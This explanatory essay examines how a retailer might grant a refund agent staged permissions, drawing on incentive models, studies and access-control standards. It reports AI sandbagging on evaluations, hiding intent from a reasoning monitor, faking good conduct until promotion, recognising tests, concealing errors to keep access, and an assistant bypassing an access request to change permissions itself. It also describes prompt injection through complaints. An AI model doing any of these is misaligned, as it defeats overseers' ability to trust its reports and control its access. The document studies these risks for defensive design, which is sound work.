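The developer's incentive has two weaknesses. The developer doesn't decide each refund, so it can only improve the agent's conduct indirectly. It also profits from whatever gets the agent promoted, which might mean tuning the agent to pass the retailer's tests.

The agent itself has the incentive only if the possibility of losing access affects what it does. Agarwal and colleagues use a deliberately narrow definition, under which an agent is "incentivized" towards a behaviour only when its training makes that behaviour more probable. They don't assume that the model consciously thinks about rewards.

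Incentives clearly work in this sense. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small language model to solve programming problems while a second model checked its code, and they adjusted both models' rewards during training. The solver produced up to 52% fewer hallucinated answers than under the best alternative they tried. When they trained a solver without a checker, it often learned to abstain from nearly every problem. A developer that harshly punished a refund agent for errors might similarly get one that hands almost every claim to a clerk.

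When the retailer raises the agent's cap from $50 to $500, the underlying model stays the same. The higher cap could still affect the agent's later choices if its instructions or memory include the access schedule and its earlier training has made it likely to act on that information. Otherwise, the retailer's decision can change the agent's conduct only if the developer uses the results in its next round of training.

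### Su's model of an agent with something to lose

In *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), Jipu Su, a researcher at the carmaker Geely and City University of Hong Kong, argues that a deployer can give a long-lived agent an incentive of its own. Su has in mind personal agents that keep an account, a mailbox and a memory from one week to the next. His proposed system records each agent's history and uses verified results to decide its budget, model and permissions. The permissions increase in stages from reading, through drafting, sending messages and running code, to spending money or deleting things. A person must approve every action in the last stage.

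Su sets three requirements for an incentive. First, the deployer must be able to set it and the agent must be able to observe it before acting. Second, it must depend on verified results, because a bonus for claimed success would reward the agent for claiming success even when it failed. Third, it must change what the agent can do or receive. A sentence in the agent's instructions about a bonus that doesn't exist meets none of these, and Su predicts that it can affect behaviour only through the model's general sensitivity to wording.

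He then derives a condition for when a lasting relationship makes careful work worthwhile. If the agent gains u_H per period from careful work and u_L from careless work, careful work is rational when

δ ≥ (u_L − u_H) / u_L

Suppose the deployer verifies every result and each success earns the agent 20. Careful work costs the agent 10 and succeeds 90% of the time, while careless work costs it 4 and succeeds 70% of the time. Careful work then nets 20 × 0.9 − 10 = 8 per period, and careless work nets 20 × 0.7 − 4 = 10. According to the formula, the agent will work carefully if δ is at least 0.2.

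The threshold of 0.2 is too optimistic. Su's proof assumes that careless work always ends the relationship and careful work always preserves it, but the rule he describes ends it after a verified failure. In the example, careful work fails 10% of the time and careless work goes unpunished 70% of the time. Accounting for both raises the threshold to about 0.59. A longer relationship still helps, but the agent has to care much more about the future.

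Su describes δ as something the deployer can design, by preserving the agent's memory, account and record. This seems half right, because the deployer can make future access depend on present conduct but can't ensure that the model gives future access any weight. Su claims that an agent informed of its record and prospects may act as if it valued the future, and that researchers can measure whether it does. He doesn't claim that agents want or feel anything.

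### The 240-run experiment

Su's experiment gave two real language models 60 tasks with checkable answers under each of four conditions, for 240 runs in total. The tasks covered scheduling meetings, summarising tables, answering questions from documents and planning projects.

The conditions varied the wording of the prompt and the resources available. Half the runs used a neutral prompt, and the prompt in the other half also said that the agent's bonus and continued employment depended on success. In the fixed condition, a small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, had one attempt and a limited thinking budget. In the enhanced condition, a program sent the more valuable tasks to a larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a bigger thinking budget, and every task got an outside check and a second attempt if the first failed.

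| Prompt | Resources | Success on all 60 tasks | Success on 15 scheduling tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Fixed | 90% | 60% |
| Bonus and employment | Fixed | 87% | 53% |
| Neutral | Enhanced | 100% | 100% |
| Bonus and employment | Enhanced | 100% | 100% |

The incentive wording had no detectable effect with fixed resources (p = 0.62). With enhanced resources, the neutral prompt already achieved a perfect score, so the incentive wording couldn't improve on it. The extra resources raised success with the neutral prompt from 0.60 to 1.00 on the scheduling tasks, the hardest group, at 4.8 times the cost. Su reports p = 0.008 for this increase in his abstract, but in his results section he reports that value for the prompt about bonuses and employment, and p = 0.032 for the neutral prompt.

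The improvement doesn't show that the prospect of more resources motivated the agent. Most of the tasks went to a different, more capable model, which had longer to think and a chance to correct its mistakes. These changes would reduce errors whatever the agent's motivation. The allocation also failed Su's own second requirement for an incentive, because the program assigned resources according to the value of the task before any work was done, so no agent could earn them by behaving well or lose them by behaving badly.

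The null result on wording is also weak evidence. Three of the four groups of tasks were so easy that the small model almost always succeeded. That left 15 tasks on which wording could make much difference, each run once per condition, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. The experiment also measured task success, whereas a retailer worried about trust would want to know whether the models took a forbidden shortcut when one was available.

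Su also simulated long careers of 3,000 tasks, where future access could matter. Removing the authority ladder reduced the return on computing costs by 48%, largely because the simulated agent then lacked permission for some valuable tasks. Removing everything that gave the agent a stake in its future changed the return by only 0.1%. Su explains that immediate rewards were already enough to motivate the agent. He names a test with weaker checking and smaller bonuses as the most important follow-up. The simulation therefore provides no support yet for the trust incentive, and even a positive result would have been weak evidence about real models, because Su programmed the agent's response to incentives himself.

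A better test would keep the model and its resources the same throughout. The researchers would give it a long series of tasks with occasional opportunities to cheat, and make its later permissions actually depend on whether anyone caught it cheating. A comparison group would get the same permissions regardless of conduct. If the first group cheated less than the comparison group, then cheated more once the researchers told it that nothing further depended on its record, that would be decent evidence of a trust incentive.

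### Other evidence on how models respond

Other studies have found that incentives do affect language models, at least in games. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews several, including one by Kirshner and colleagues in which some models offered contracts and others chose how much costly effort to make. The models offering contracts tended to choose enforceable incentives over arrangements based on trust, and more deliberation brought their behaviour closer to what economic theory predicts. But a model trained on economics texts may recognise the game and play it as the textbook recommends, so these results don't establish that it would protect its own access while processing refunds.

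Models can also notice an incentive and not yield to it. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) had agents act as auditors under pressure from an audit partner or a client's chief financial officer. Adding a career inducement or a hint about employment never made the agents yield more. In all twelve settings they moved less in the direction of the pressure than they did after a filler message of the same length, although the difference was significant in only seven. Agents built on closed models, whose weights aren't public, nearly always described the finance chief's hint as a threat and usually escalated it. Auditing standards require this response, which suggests that the agents were following their role more than any interest in keeping it. The result is encouraging for deployers worried about bribery, but it also gives them less reason to hope that fear of demotion will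 keep an agent honest.

*Instrumental Choices* (2026) comes closer to the retailer's problem by measuring how often agents break a rule when doing so would help them finish a task. Violations were rare overall. Making it more useful to break the rule, or necessary for success, increased violations more than raising the stakes or telling the agent that its existence was at risk. The study found no direct evidence that the agents were planning strategically against their users.

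These agents seem to respond more to G than to V in the inequality. If the refund agent does too, the retailer will benefit more from removing useful shortcuts than from telling the agent which promotions it might lose. For example, an agent that has to close every claim within an hour has a reason to refund doubtful ones, and a longer deadline would remove that reason.

### Whether an agent can have a reputation to lose

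Su's persistent agents may be an exception to the World Economic Forum's caveat that agents, unlike employees, have no reputation to protect. An agent that keeps the same identity and memory for months, and whose record determines its permissions, has something that works like a reputation. Su would also withhold part of the agent's budget until it had completed a minimum period of service, much as an employer defers part of someone's pay.

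A reputation deters misconduct only if losing it has serious consequences. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) examines markets in which an agent's identity isn't tied to an accountable person or company. If whoever controls the agent can easily abandon a damaged identity and create another, the loss needn't be permanent, and reputation alone may not deter misconduct. A developer could, for instance, withdraw a refund agent with a bad record and offer the same model to the next retailer under a new name. Linking each agent's record to a verified company would prevent this, but the reputation at stake would then be mainly the company's.

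Su warns that making continued operation valuable to an agent also gives it something to lose from termination, so a capable agent could learn to protect its position. The value of continued operation, V, would then both discourage misuse and give the agent a reason to resist demotion or interfere with the records that might lead to it.

This applies even to an agent that has never misused its access. Suppose it notices that it has paid the wrong customer. At the last stage, δV is 54 and the retailer has a 50% chance of finding the error. If the retailer punishes every error with a permanent loss of access, the agent loses 54 by reporting the error and 27 on average by hiding it, so an agent that cared about its access would keep quiet. If it lost only 5 for a reported mistake, perhaps through a week at a lower stage, it would do better to report. The retailer should limit such leniency to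 refunds it can recover, because otherwise the agent could pay a forbidden claim on purpose and report it as a mistake.

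## Setting the pace when good behaviour may be strategic

An agent will have a clean record if it hides its mistakes to keep its access, or if it waits for a higher refund limit before misusing it. The retailer has to decide how fast to expand an agent's permissions when the agent may be behaving well only to get them.

### What a clean record teaches

Suppose the retailer starts out 90% confident that its agent is trustworthy, meaning that it never deliberately misuses its access. If the agent is untrustworthy, a clerk who reviews one of its refunds will see clear misuse with probability s. By Bayes' rule, the retailer's confidence after n clean reviews should be

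0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − s)^n)

The second term in the denominator is the chance that the agent is untrustworthy and has passed n reviews without a visible slip. If s is 1% and n is 299, the number of clean reviews that rules out an honest error rate of 1%, then 0.99^299 is about 0.05 and the retailer's confidence rises to 0.9 / 0.905, or about 99.5%.

If an untrustworthy agent never slips before the last stage, s is zero and the retailer's confidence stays at 90% after any number of clean reviews.

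The retailer probably doesn't know which of these assumptions is right. The last column of this table is for the case where half of the untrustworthy agents slip in 1% of reviewed actions and the other half wait.

| Clean reviews | All untrustworthy agents slip | All of them wait | Half slip and half wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 59 | 94.2% | 90% | 92.1% |
| 299 | 99.5% | 90% | 94.5% |
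| 2,995 | Over 99.9% | 90% | 94.7% |

In the mixed case, the retailer learns most of what it can from the first 299 reviews. Nearly all the agents that slip have done so by then, and further reviews can't identify the others.

If an untrustworthy agent would cause the full $80,000 loss possible at stage 3, the expected loss on promotion after 299 clean reviews is about $440 when all such agents slip, $4,400 in the mixed case and $8,000 when they all wait. The expected loss at stage 2, before any reviews, was $1,600. The retailer can't tell from the clean record which assumption is right, so promotion could leave it with a much lower expected loss than it started with or one as much as five times higher.

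### What an agent can fake

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) models an AI agent whose aims and abilities the deployer doesn't know. The deployer observes the agent's behaviour, for example in a test or during a probation period, and then decides what to permit. Bergemann and colleagues call this behaviour a *report*. An agent may give a misleading report if it benefits from doing so.

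In their model, an agent can hide a capability but can't fake one. If the refund agent correctly judges 50 difficult laptop claims, the retailer knows it can judge such claims. If it gets most of them wrong, the retailer can't tell whether it lacks the ability or chose not to use it.

Good conduct doesn't seem to have the same protection. Bergemann and colleagues count pretending to be better aligned as a misreport, and in one example, where the agents differ only in their aims, they assume that any agent can imitate any other. They don't prove that good conduct can always be faked. But paying a correct refund takes ability and access, and an agent with bad aims can have both. A record of a thousand correct refunds is therefore hard to produce without competence, but a competent agent with bad intentions could produce one fairly easily.

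The only protection is that an untrustworthy agent has to pass up chances for misuse to look trustworthy. Under the compliance inequality, it will do so only if it values its future access enough. Requiring a clean record therefore tends to filter out agents that care little about promotion and leave those that care a lot, including any that want it for the wrong reasons. Stronger threats and bigger promised promotions improve the agent's conduct at stage 2, but they also make that conduct weaker evidence of what it will do at stage 3.

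Bergemann and colleagues describe a second route, selection, which doesn't require an agent to understand the access schedule. If developers retrain or withdraw the agents they catch misbehaving, the ones that remain will include those that misbehave only where oversight is weak. Bergemann and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model was trained against a monitor that read its written reasoning. The model learned to hide its intent while still exploiting the task. A developer that keeps correcting its refund agent until it passes the retailer's reviews could accidentally teach it to hide its intent too.

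### When a test can safely set the limit

Bergemann and colleagues then ask when a deployer should let a capability test decide how much an agent may do. In their example, the right action is a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent always prefers a number higher than the right one by a fixed bias. The deployer can't see the right number, but it can cap the number the agent chooses. The deployer's loss is the square of the distance between the agent's action and the right one.

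Suppose the retailer's correct refund can be anywhere between $0 and $500, and the agent prefers to overpay every claim by $125. The best cap in the model is $375. The agent then hits the cap on every claim worth more than $250, and those claims average $375. An agent with a larger bias needs a lower cap.

If more capable agents are less biased, the deployer can set a higher cap for a higher test score and do as well as if it knew everything about the agent. This works because a capable agent gains nothing by deliberately failing the test, and a weak one can't pass it.

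If more capable agents are more biased, the test is useless for setting caps. Suppose a weak agent can handle refunds only up to $400 and overpays by $50, while a strong one can handle any refund and overpays by $150. The retailer would like to cap the strong agent at $350 and the weak one at $400, but the strong agent can fail the test on purpose to get the higher cap. The retailer does best to ignore the test and give both agents the same cap, about $388 if the two are equally likely.

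Unlike the deployer in this example, a retailer doesn't know how bias changes with capability. A schedule that gives more permissions for higher capability scores is at least safe from agents that hide their ability, but it may still give the most access to the worst agent.

### Tian's model of staged autonomy

An economic model can produce gradually widening access without the agent proving anything. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, gives an example in which a designer decides at each date how much control to hand to an agent. The agent privately knows how much it values that control, and it pays the designer for it. The symbols are:

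- t: the date, starting at 1.
- q_t: the control the designer gives the agent at date t.
- η_t: the agent's private type, a measure related to its capability of how much it values each unit of control. The first type, η₁, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
- ρ: how strongly each type depends on the one before. The next type is ρη_t plus a random shock.
- a_t: the rate at which the agent uses its control, from 0 to 1. The designer recommends a rate, but the agent chooses.
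- ā: the rate the agent would choose if nobody rewarded it for using more or less.
- γ: how much the agent dislikes departing from ā.
- β: how much the designer gains when the agent uses its control.

In each period the agent gets η_t q_t − (γ/2)(a_t − ā)² before payments, and the designer gets βq_t a_t − q_t²/2. If the designer knew the agent's type, the best level of control would be

q_t = γ(η_t + βā) / (γ − β²)

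When the type is private, the designer replaces η_t in this formula with a lower number, the *virtual type*:

η_t − (1 − η₁)ρ^(t−1)

If β = 0.5, γ = 1 and ā = 0.3, and the type happens to stay at 0.6 throughout, control with full information is (0.6 + 0.15) / 0.75 = 1.00 at every date. When the type is private and ρ is 0.5, the virtual type at the first date is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so control is 0.35 / 0.75 = 0.47. At the second date the deduction halves from 0.4 to 0.2, and control rises to 0.73.

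| Date | Control, ρ = 0.5 | Control, ρ = 0.9 | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

In the model, the designer holds back control at the start for a commercial reason, not so that the agent can gradually earn trust like a new employee, as the first column might suggest. An agent that values control highly could claim to value it less and pay a lower price, so the designer attaches less control to the low claim to make it unattractive. Airlines have a similar reason to limit the comfort of economy seats. An agent with the highest initial type gets its full allowance on the first day.

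Control then widens because what the agent privately knew at the start becomes less relevant to its current type. The agent's conduct doesn't appear in the formula. When ρ is 0.9, the initial information stays relevant longer, so the gap closes slowly. As ρ approaches 1, the gap hardly closes, and control for this agent stays near 0.47.

The model's support for staged release of the refund agent therefore depends on what the agent is hiding. Private information about this month's claims goes out of date quickly, but a hidden aim acquired in training could last until the developer changes the agent's underlying model, which would make ρ close to 1. So the model offers the least support for widening access over time when the agent has a hidden aim, which is the case that worries the retailer most.

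The rising figures also depend on luck. When ρ is 0.5, the type stays at 0.6 only if a positive shock of 0.3 arrives at every later date. Without shocks, the type halves from one date to the next, and control falls from 0.47 to 0.23 by the fourth date. Tian notes that, in general, control needn't rise steadily.

The designer must also be able to reward the agent enough for using its control at the recommended rate, as the table assumes. If the largest reward per unit of use were 0.3, control with ρ at 0.5 would be 0.47, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85.

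Two of Tian's assumptions are hard to apply to the retailer. The first is that the agent pays for control. The refund agent has no money, so the nearest equivalent is a developer that offers a lower fee in return for a wider deployment. The retailer would then learn how much the developer values that deployment, but not whether the agent is honest.

The other assumption is that the designer commits to the whole schedule in advance. Once the agent has truthfully reported a type of 0.6, the low initial control is no longer needed, and both sides could gain by moving straight to 1.00 and sharing the benefit. An agent that expects this has less to lose by understating its type at the start. A retailer that can rewrite its schedule at any time will struggle to make such a commitment credible. Tian leaves the case of limited commitment for later work.

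### When a high score costs the agent access

Deliberately performing below one's ability in a test is called *sandbagging*. Tian has a second example that predicts how much of it to expect. An agent takes an evaluation and may score anything up to its true ability. Scoring lower has a small cost for the agent, equal to half the square of the shortfall. With probability ω the score counts towards a later decision on deployment, and each extra unit of score then lowers the chance of deployment by ν. The agent values deployment at B and discounts the future by δ. Its best choice is to underperform by

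δBων

or to score zero if its ability is lower than that.

Suppose δ is 0.9, B is 1, and the designer uses the score half the time, so ω is 0.5. Suppose also that ν is 0.4, which means that every extra 0.1 on a score that counts lowers the chance of deployment by four percentage points. The agent then underperforms by 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18, so if it could have scored 0.80, it scores 0.62. If the designer always uses the score, ω is 1 and the same agent scores 0.44. The evaluation is the same in both cases, but its results are less accurate when the designer uses it more.

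If the designer knew all four numbers, it could add the shortfall back. But the designer is unlikely to know B, because B depends on the agent's aims. Adding the shortfall back also fails for weaker agents, because when the shortfall is 0.36, every agent with an ability of 0.36 or less scores zero.

Models have behaved this way in some experiments. Bergemann and colleagues cite work by Meinke and colleagues and by OpenAI, both from 2024, in which models underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions or the removal of a capability. They also cite van der Weij and colleagues, who found that models could do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on general benchmarks. In the Meinke and OpenAI experiments, the models were told what a high score would lead to, so we can't infer from the results how often a model would work this out for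 itself.

Tian's result covers only scores that restrict access or leave it unchanged. The refund schedule mostly works the other way, since a better record opens the next stage. If we reverse the sign of ν in the same equations, the agent has no reason to underperform. It scores as high as its ability allows, so a test of competence becomes more reliable.

A test of conduct doesn't improve in the same way, because an agent can behave well during the test whatever its real intentions are. If a schedule rewards high scores, its tests may therefore measure skill accurately but make the agent's character look better than it is. *The Confidence Game* (2026) deals with another signal an agent might distort, its stated confidence, which it can adjust to win delegated work.

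Many deployers will use both kinds of test at once. Accurate drafts of large refunds help the refund agent reach stage 3, so it has reason to draft them as well as it can. But if the retailer also tests whether the agent could break into the payment system, and adds supervision if it can, the agent has a reason to fail. The retailer should treat a successful break-in as evidence that the agent has this ability, but shouldn't conclude from a failure that the agent lacks it.

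### Starting small

Economists have studied a similar problem between business partners who don't know whether they can trust each other. In *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999), two partners jointly choose the stakes of their relationship, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray the other. Watson shows that a strong condition on renegotiation selects an equilibrium in which the stakes start low. In the best equilibria of the related *Starting Small and Commitment*, the stakes also generally start low and grow. It quickly becomes clear which partners are trustworthy, and two trustworthy partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at first.

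Starting small can separate the two types because an untrustworthy partner may take a small gain now rather than wait for a larger one. Whether the partner does so depends on how fast the stakes grow, which gives the retailer a rough guide to pace.

Suppose the agent plans a single large misuse, after which it will lose its access. The gain is proportional to the retailer's exposure, so promotion from stage 2 to stage 3 multiplies it by five. If the agent values a gain one month away at 0.9 of the same gain today, waiting is worthwhile if 5 × 0.9^m is greater than 1, where m is the number of months until promotion. That holds for up to 15 months. Under the refund schedule, the agent could earn promotion after about 105 days, or three and a half months. Waiting that long is worth about 3.5 times as much as acting at once, so a dishonest agent with these preferences would wait.

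A 16-month wait would make the agent misbehave at stage 2, where it can do $16,000 of damage instead of $80,000. But an honest agent would also spend those 16 months sending claims above $50 to a clerk. If the agent is patient enough to value next month's gain at 0.99 of today's, the retailer would have to wait 161 months, or more than 13 years. Delay is therefore a poor defence against a patient agent, and nobody knows what discount factor, if any, describes a refund agent.

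Someone also has to detect misuse at stage 2. The partners in Watson's model learn from betrayal, but a clerk who reads only a fifth of refunds may never see the agent's misuse.

Starting small is more dependable for learning about ability than about intentions. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) looks at buyers who place a trial order with a supplier in a developing country to find out whether it can handle a large project. A supplier that lacks the skill to fill the trial order can't fake success. The retailer's early stages are likewise a good test of the agent's ability.

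### Tests that look like real work

An agent that waits until the last stage to misbehave needs to know when it has reached that stage. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) proposes withholding that knowledge. The deployer gives the agent N simulated tasks and perhaps one real one. The tasks all look alike and the agent keeps no memory of earlier ones, so even if it knows the rules, it can't tell whether the current task is a test or how many it has already passed.

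In their model, a misaligned agent gains R from behaving badly in the real task and loses 1 from behaving well in it. Bad behaviour in a test gains it nothing. Suppose the deployer commits to using only an agent that behaves well in every test. If the misaligned agent always behaves badly, it never reaches the real task. If it always behaves well, it reaches the real task and behaves well there too, which leaves it worse off than if the deployer had rejected it. Its best option is to behave well some of the time, with probability

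(N / (N + 1)) × (R / (R + 1))

An agent with R = 9 has a lot to gain. With ten tests, it behaves well about 82% of the time in each, so its chance of passing all ten is 0.82^10, or about 13%. With 50 tests, its chance of passing them all is about 0.2%. A retailer that began 90% confident in its agent would be 98.5% confident after ten clean hidden tests and 99.98% confident after 50. If the agent could recognise every test, the retailer's confidence would stay at 90%.

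The pass mark has to be strict. Chen and colleagues show that when the deployer accepts any agent that behaves well in a set share of many tests, a misaligned agent may aim to behave well just often enough to pass. With a pass mark of 80%, the agent with R = 9 would behave well slightly more than 80% of the time, both in the tests and in real work. Such an agent may be worth having in some jobs, but a retailer can't use one that cheats on nearly a fifth of its refunds.

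A strict pass mark can fail an honest agent that makes occasional mistakes, a case that Chen and colleagues leave out because their aligned agent never makes any. An honest agent that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of failing at least one of 50 tests. The hidden tests should therefore offer clear opportunities for misuse that an honest agent is unlikely to take by accident. For example, a customer could promise a five-star rating in return for a refund that the policy plainly forbids.

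Instead of wiping the agent's memory, the deployer could keep it unsure whether a task is a test by committing to a random number of tests. If anything from zero to nine tests is equally likely, the first task is real one time in ten, and in the model a misaligned agent does best to misbehave straight away. The deployer catches it nine times in ten. But one time in ten, the deployer has to give full access to an agent it hasn't tested, and it would be tempted to back out. Chen and colleagues find that if the agent remembers everything and the deployer can't commit, testing doesn't help in equilibrium. If the agent has imperfect recall, the deployer can screen out misaligned agents without committing in advance.

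The results also depend on the misaligned agent being extreme enough that it would rather be rejected by the deployer than behave well in the real task. Chen and colleagues show that an agent that would rather behave well than be rejected will behave well throughout if its deployment depends on doing so. The deployer then learns nothing about the agent's aims from its record, but in the model the agent also behaves as well as an aligned one.

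Hidden tests are easier to arrange for refunds than for many other jobs. The retailer can put invented claims into the daily queue, route their payments to an account it owns, and check the results against known answers. Each claim has to start from the same saved version of the agent, which rules out the long-lived memory that Su's proposal for giving agents a reputation depends on. Chen and colleagues also ask whether repeatedly running an agent with an altered memory might be unethical if AI systems turn out to have welfare.

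Their model also ends with one deployment decision. But a refund agent works for months, and it could learn that a stage is real from what happens afterwards, such as a customer writing back to thank it.

### Whether agents can recognise the tests

Hidden tests can work without being perfect copies of real work. Chen and colleagues prove that, given enough tests, a deployer can screen out misaligned agents almost perfectly even when the agent sees clues about whether a task is real. The proof requires every clue to appear in the tests with some minimum frequency. If a clue appears only in real work, such as a confirmation from the bank, an agent can behave well until it sees that clue.

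Tests become much less useful even if the agent can recognise only some of them. Suppose that 80% of the retailer's 50 tests contain a giveaway, such as a customer with no earlier orders, and that real claims never do. The agent with R = 9 behaves well whenever it sees the giveaway and sometimes misbehaves when it doesn't. Under Chen and colleagues' payoffs, its chance of passing all 50 tests rises from 0.2% to about 14%, so the 50 tests are about as useful as ten without the giveaway.

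Current models can recognise some tests. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, in which frontier models distinguished evaluation transcripts from those of real use at rates well above chance. They also cite Anthropic's documents on two of its 2026 models, which report that a version of Mythos 5 became more aware of its grader during training, and that Opus 5 can tell evaluations from real use when asked but rarely states a belief that it is being tested in more realistic tests. A retailer that searches an agent's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test" could therefore miss many cases in which the agent recognises one.

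An agent can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. None of these results involve refunds, so the retailer would have to measure recognition on its own claims. It could give the agent 100 invented claims and 100 real ones and ask it to tell them apart. An agent that guessed would usually get between 43% and 57% right, so a score of 70% would mean the tests need improving.

A score of 50% would not prove that the agent can't recognise tests, because it could be concealing that ability. The retailer can get some further evidence by comparing how the agent handles invented and real claims. If it refuses 95% of the invented claims that it is forbidden to approve, but an audit of closed cases finds that it refused only 80% of similar real ones, it is probably telling them apart, even if it scored 50% when asked to.

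### A cap that never lifts

The remaining option is to stop widening access at a level where the retailer could absorb the losses if the agent turned out to be untrustworthy. Fudenberg and Liang take this general approach, limiting the harm a misaligned AI can do instead of trying to detect misalignment.

The retailer can calculate the cap from the largest loss it could bear. If that loss is $20,000 and the retailer needs two days to notice a problem and stop the agent, the highest acceptable cap is $10,000 a day. That rules out Stage 3, which has a cap of $40,000, however many clean refunds the agent has issued.

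A permanent cap also reduces what an agent gains by waiting to misuse its permissions. If promotion to the last stage raises the daily limit from $8,000 to only $10,000, the gain from a single misuse grows by a quarter rather than fivefold. An agent that values next month's gain at 0.9 of today's would then misuse its permissions immediately if promotion were at least three months away, so an ordinary probation period could expose it.

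The limit also prevents a good agent from ever doing all the work it could. How much this matters depends on how many claims exceed the limit. If there are 20 a day, a clerk who spends three minutes on each can approve them in an hour. If most of the retailer's claims are for laptops, most will exceed a low limit, and the retailer will have much less reason to use the agent.

The retailer can raise the cap without trusting the agent more if it detects problems faster and sets an hourly limit on payments. When the retailer tests its detection with planted errors, the result doesn't depend on the agent's motives, as long as the agent can't interfere with the check.

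## Enforcing limits and locking an agent out

A cap limits the retailer's losses regardless of the agent's motives, as long as the agent can't change or bypass it. Whether the agent can do so depends on which system checks the cap and which records that system uses.

### One refund, from claim to payment

Suppose a customer wants $42 back for a broken lamp and the agent is at stage 2. The agent reads the complaint and calls its refund tool. So far, this call is only text the model has produced, giving an order number, an amount and a card.

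The call goes to a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools. The gateway looks up the agent's stage, finds that the agent may issue refunds of up to $50 by itself, and forwards the call to the payment service. The payment service then does its own checks. It looks up the order and confirms that the customer paid at least $42 and hasn't already had the money back, that the refund is going to the card used for the purchase, and that another $42 would keep the day's total within $8,000. If every check passes, it sends the money and adds an entry to a log that the agent can't edit.

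The payment service needs its own checks because an agent may try to bypass the gateway. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by the product leader Vivek Vuppala, describes a test of an assistant meant to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. Without being attacked or told to, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly. Vuppala recommends that the application that holds the permission recognise the assistant and refuse the change.

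The agent must not be able to edit any record these checks use, just as it can't edit the record of its own stage. Otherwise it could mark its own refunds as "approved by a clerk". At stage 4 the agent can edit customer accounts, so the payment service should take the card number from the original transaction rather than from the account.

The service has to pay exactly the request it checked, because otherwise someone could change $42 to $420 between the check and the payment. It also has to avoid paying twice if the payment goes through but the confirmation never reaches the agent, since the agent will probably try again. Vuppala's design gives a repeated request the original tracking number instead of creating a second one. A refund system can do the same by attaching a unique reference to each refund and paying each reference only once.

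None of these checks can show that the lamp was broken. A fraudulent $42 claim passes all of them, so the retailer still needs the clerk to review claims.

### Why an instruction isn't enforcement

Writing "never refund more than $50" in the agent's prompt doesn't change what its login allows. An instruction hidden in a complaint reaches the model as text, just as the retailer's does, and the model may follow the wrong one. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the internet company Cloudflare, Silverlock argues that a limit isn't a boundary if someone can talk their way past it.

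*Delegation Without Trust* (2026), which examines systems of several cooperating agents, treats it as most important that ordinary infrastructure makes every authorisation decision. If the model controls access, an attacker who hijacks the model gets access too. Asking a second model to approve the first one's actions is a weaker fix than it looks. Silverlock accepts that guessing an agent's intent can help in judging risk, but an attacker can influence that guess through the same text used to hijack the agent.

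Instructions are still worth writing because they reduce how often an agent attempts forbidden actions, and they cover judgements that a simple program can't check, such as whether a photo shows real damage.

The retailer can test its enforcement by adapting three runs that Vuppala recommends. In the first, the agent handles an ordinary $42 claim, and the customer should receive the money. In the second, the customer pleads for $60 and the tester lets the agent try to pay it. The payment service should reject the payment, leaving the balance unchanged. In the third, the tester cuts the connection just after a payment, lets the agent retry, and confirms that the customer received only one refund.

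### Identity and credentials

The agent needs its own identity. If it borrows a clerk's login, the payment service can't distinguish it from the clerk and so can't apply the agent's limits. The log will also attribute the agent's actions to the clerk.

Much of the technology for enforcing an agent's limits comes from OAuth, a family of standards that lets one program use another on someone's behalf without knowing that person's password. The program presents a *token*, a string that represents the permission. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes two ways of acting for someone else. With *impersonation*, the token identifies only the clerk, so the payment service can't tell that an agent is involved. With *delegation*, the token also identifies the agent as acting for the clerk.

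Token Exchange lets a program trade one token for another that suits a particular service. The refund agent could hold a general token for its job and exchange it for one that works only at the payment service. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts 60 seconds.

A token can still be too broad if it just permits "refunds". *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, defines a way to request something more specific, such as a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant's bank account. The retailer's equivalent would be a refund of $42, for this order, to the card that paid for it. The server that issues the token and the service that receives it have to enforce these details together. The retailer still has to decide what the agent should be allowed to do, because neither standard determines that.

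To guard against stolen tokens, Silverlock's design ties each token to a secret key held by the *harness*, the software that runs the model and passes on its tool calls. A thief who copies the token can't use it without the key, which the model never sees. DPoP, the standard Silverlock would use for this, proves which address a request went to but doesn't cover its contents, so something else still has to check the amount.

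These standards don't yet work together well for agents. The draft proposal *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent an agent acting for someone across different kinds of token. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible project to demonstrate identity standards for agents, on which the US standards agency NIST asked for comments in February 2026.

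### Caps, and permissions passed to other agents

A token for one $42 refund contains no information about the other refunds that day, so the payment service has to keep a running total and reserve each amount before paying it. Suppose the total stands at $7,960 and two copies of the agent each request $40 at once. If the service checks both requests against $7,960, both pass and the total reaches $8,040, which exceeds the daily limit. If it reserves the first $40 before checking the second request, it refuses the second. An hourly limit works the same way, with a separate total for each hour.

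The refund agent might also hand part of its work to another agent, such as one that examines photos for signs of editing. That agent needs to read one photo and doesn't need the payment login. *Delegation Without Trust* requires each delegation to narrow permissions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* adds "meta-permissions", which govern what an agent may pass on. An agent that is competent to issue refunds may not be good at judging whether another agent should issue them.

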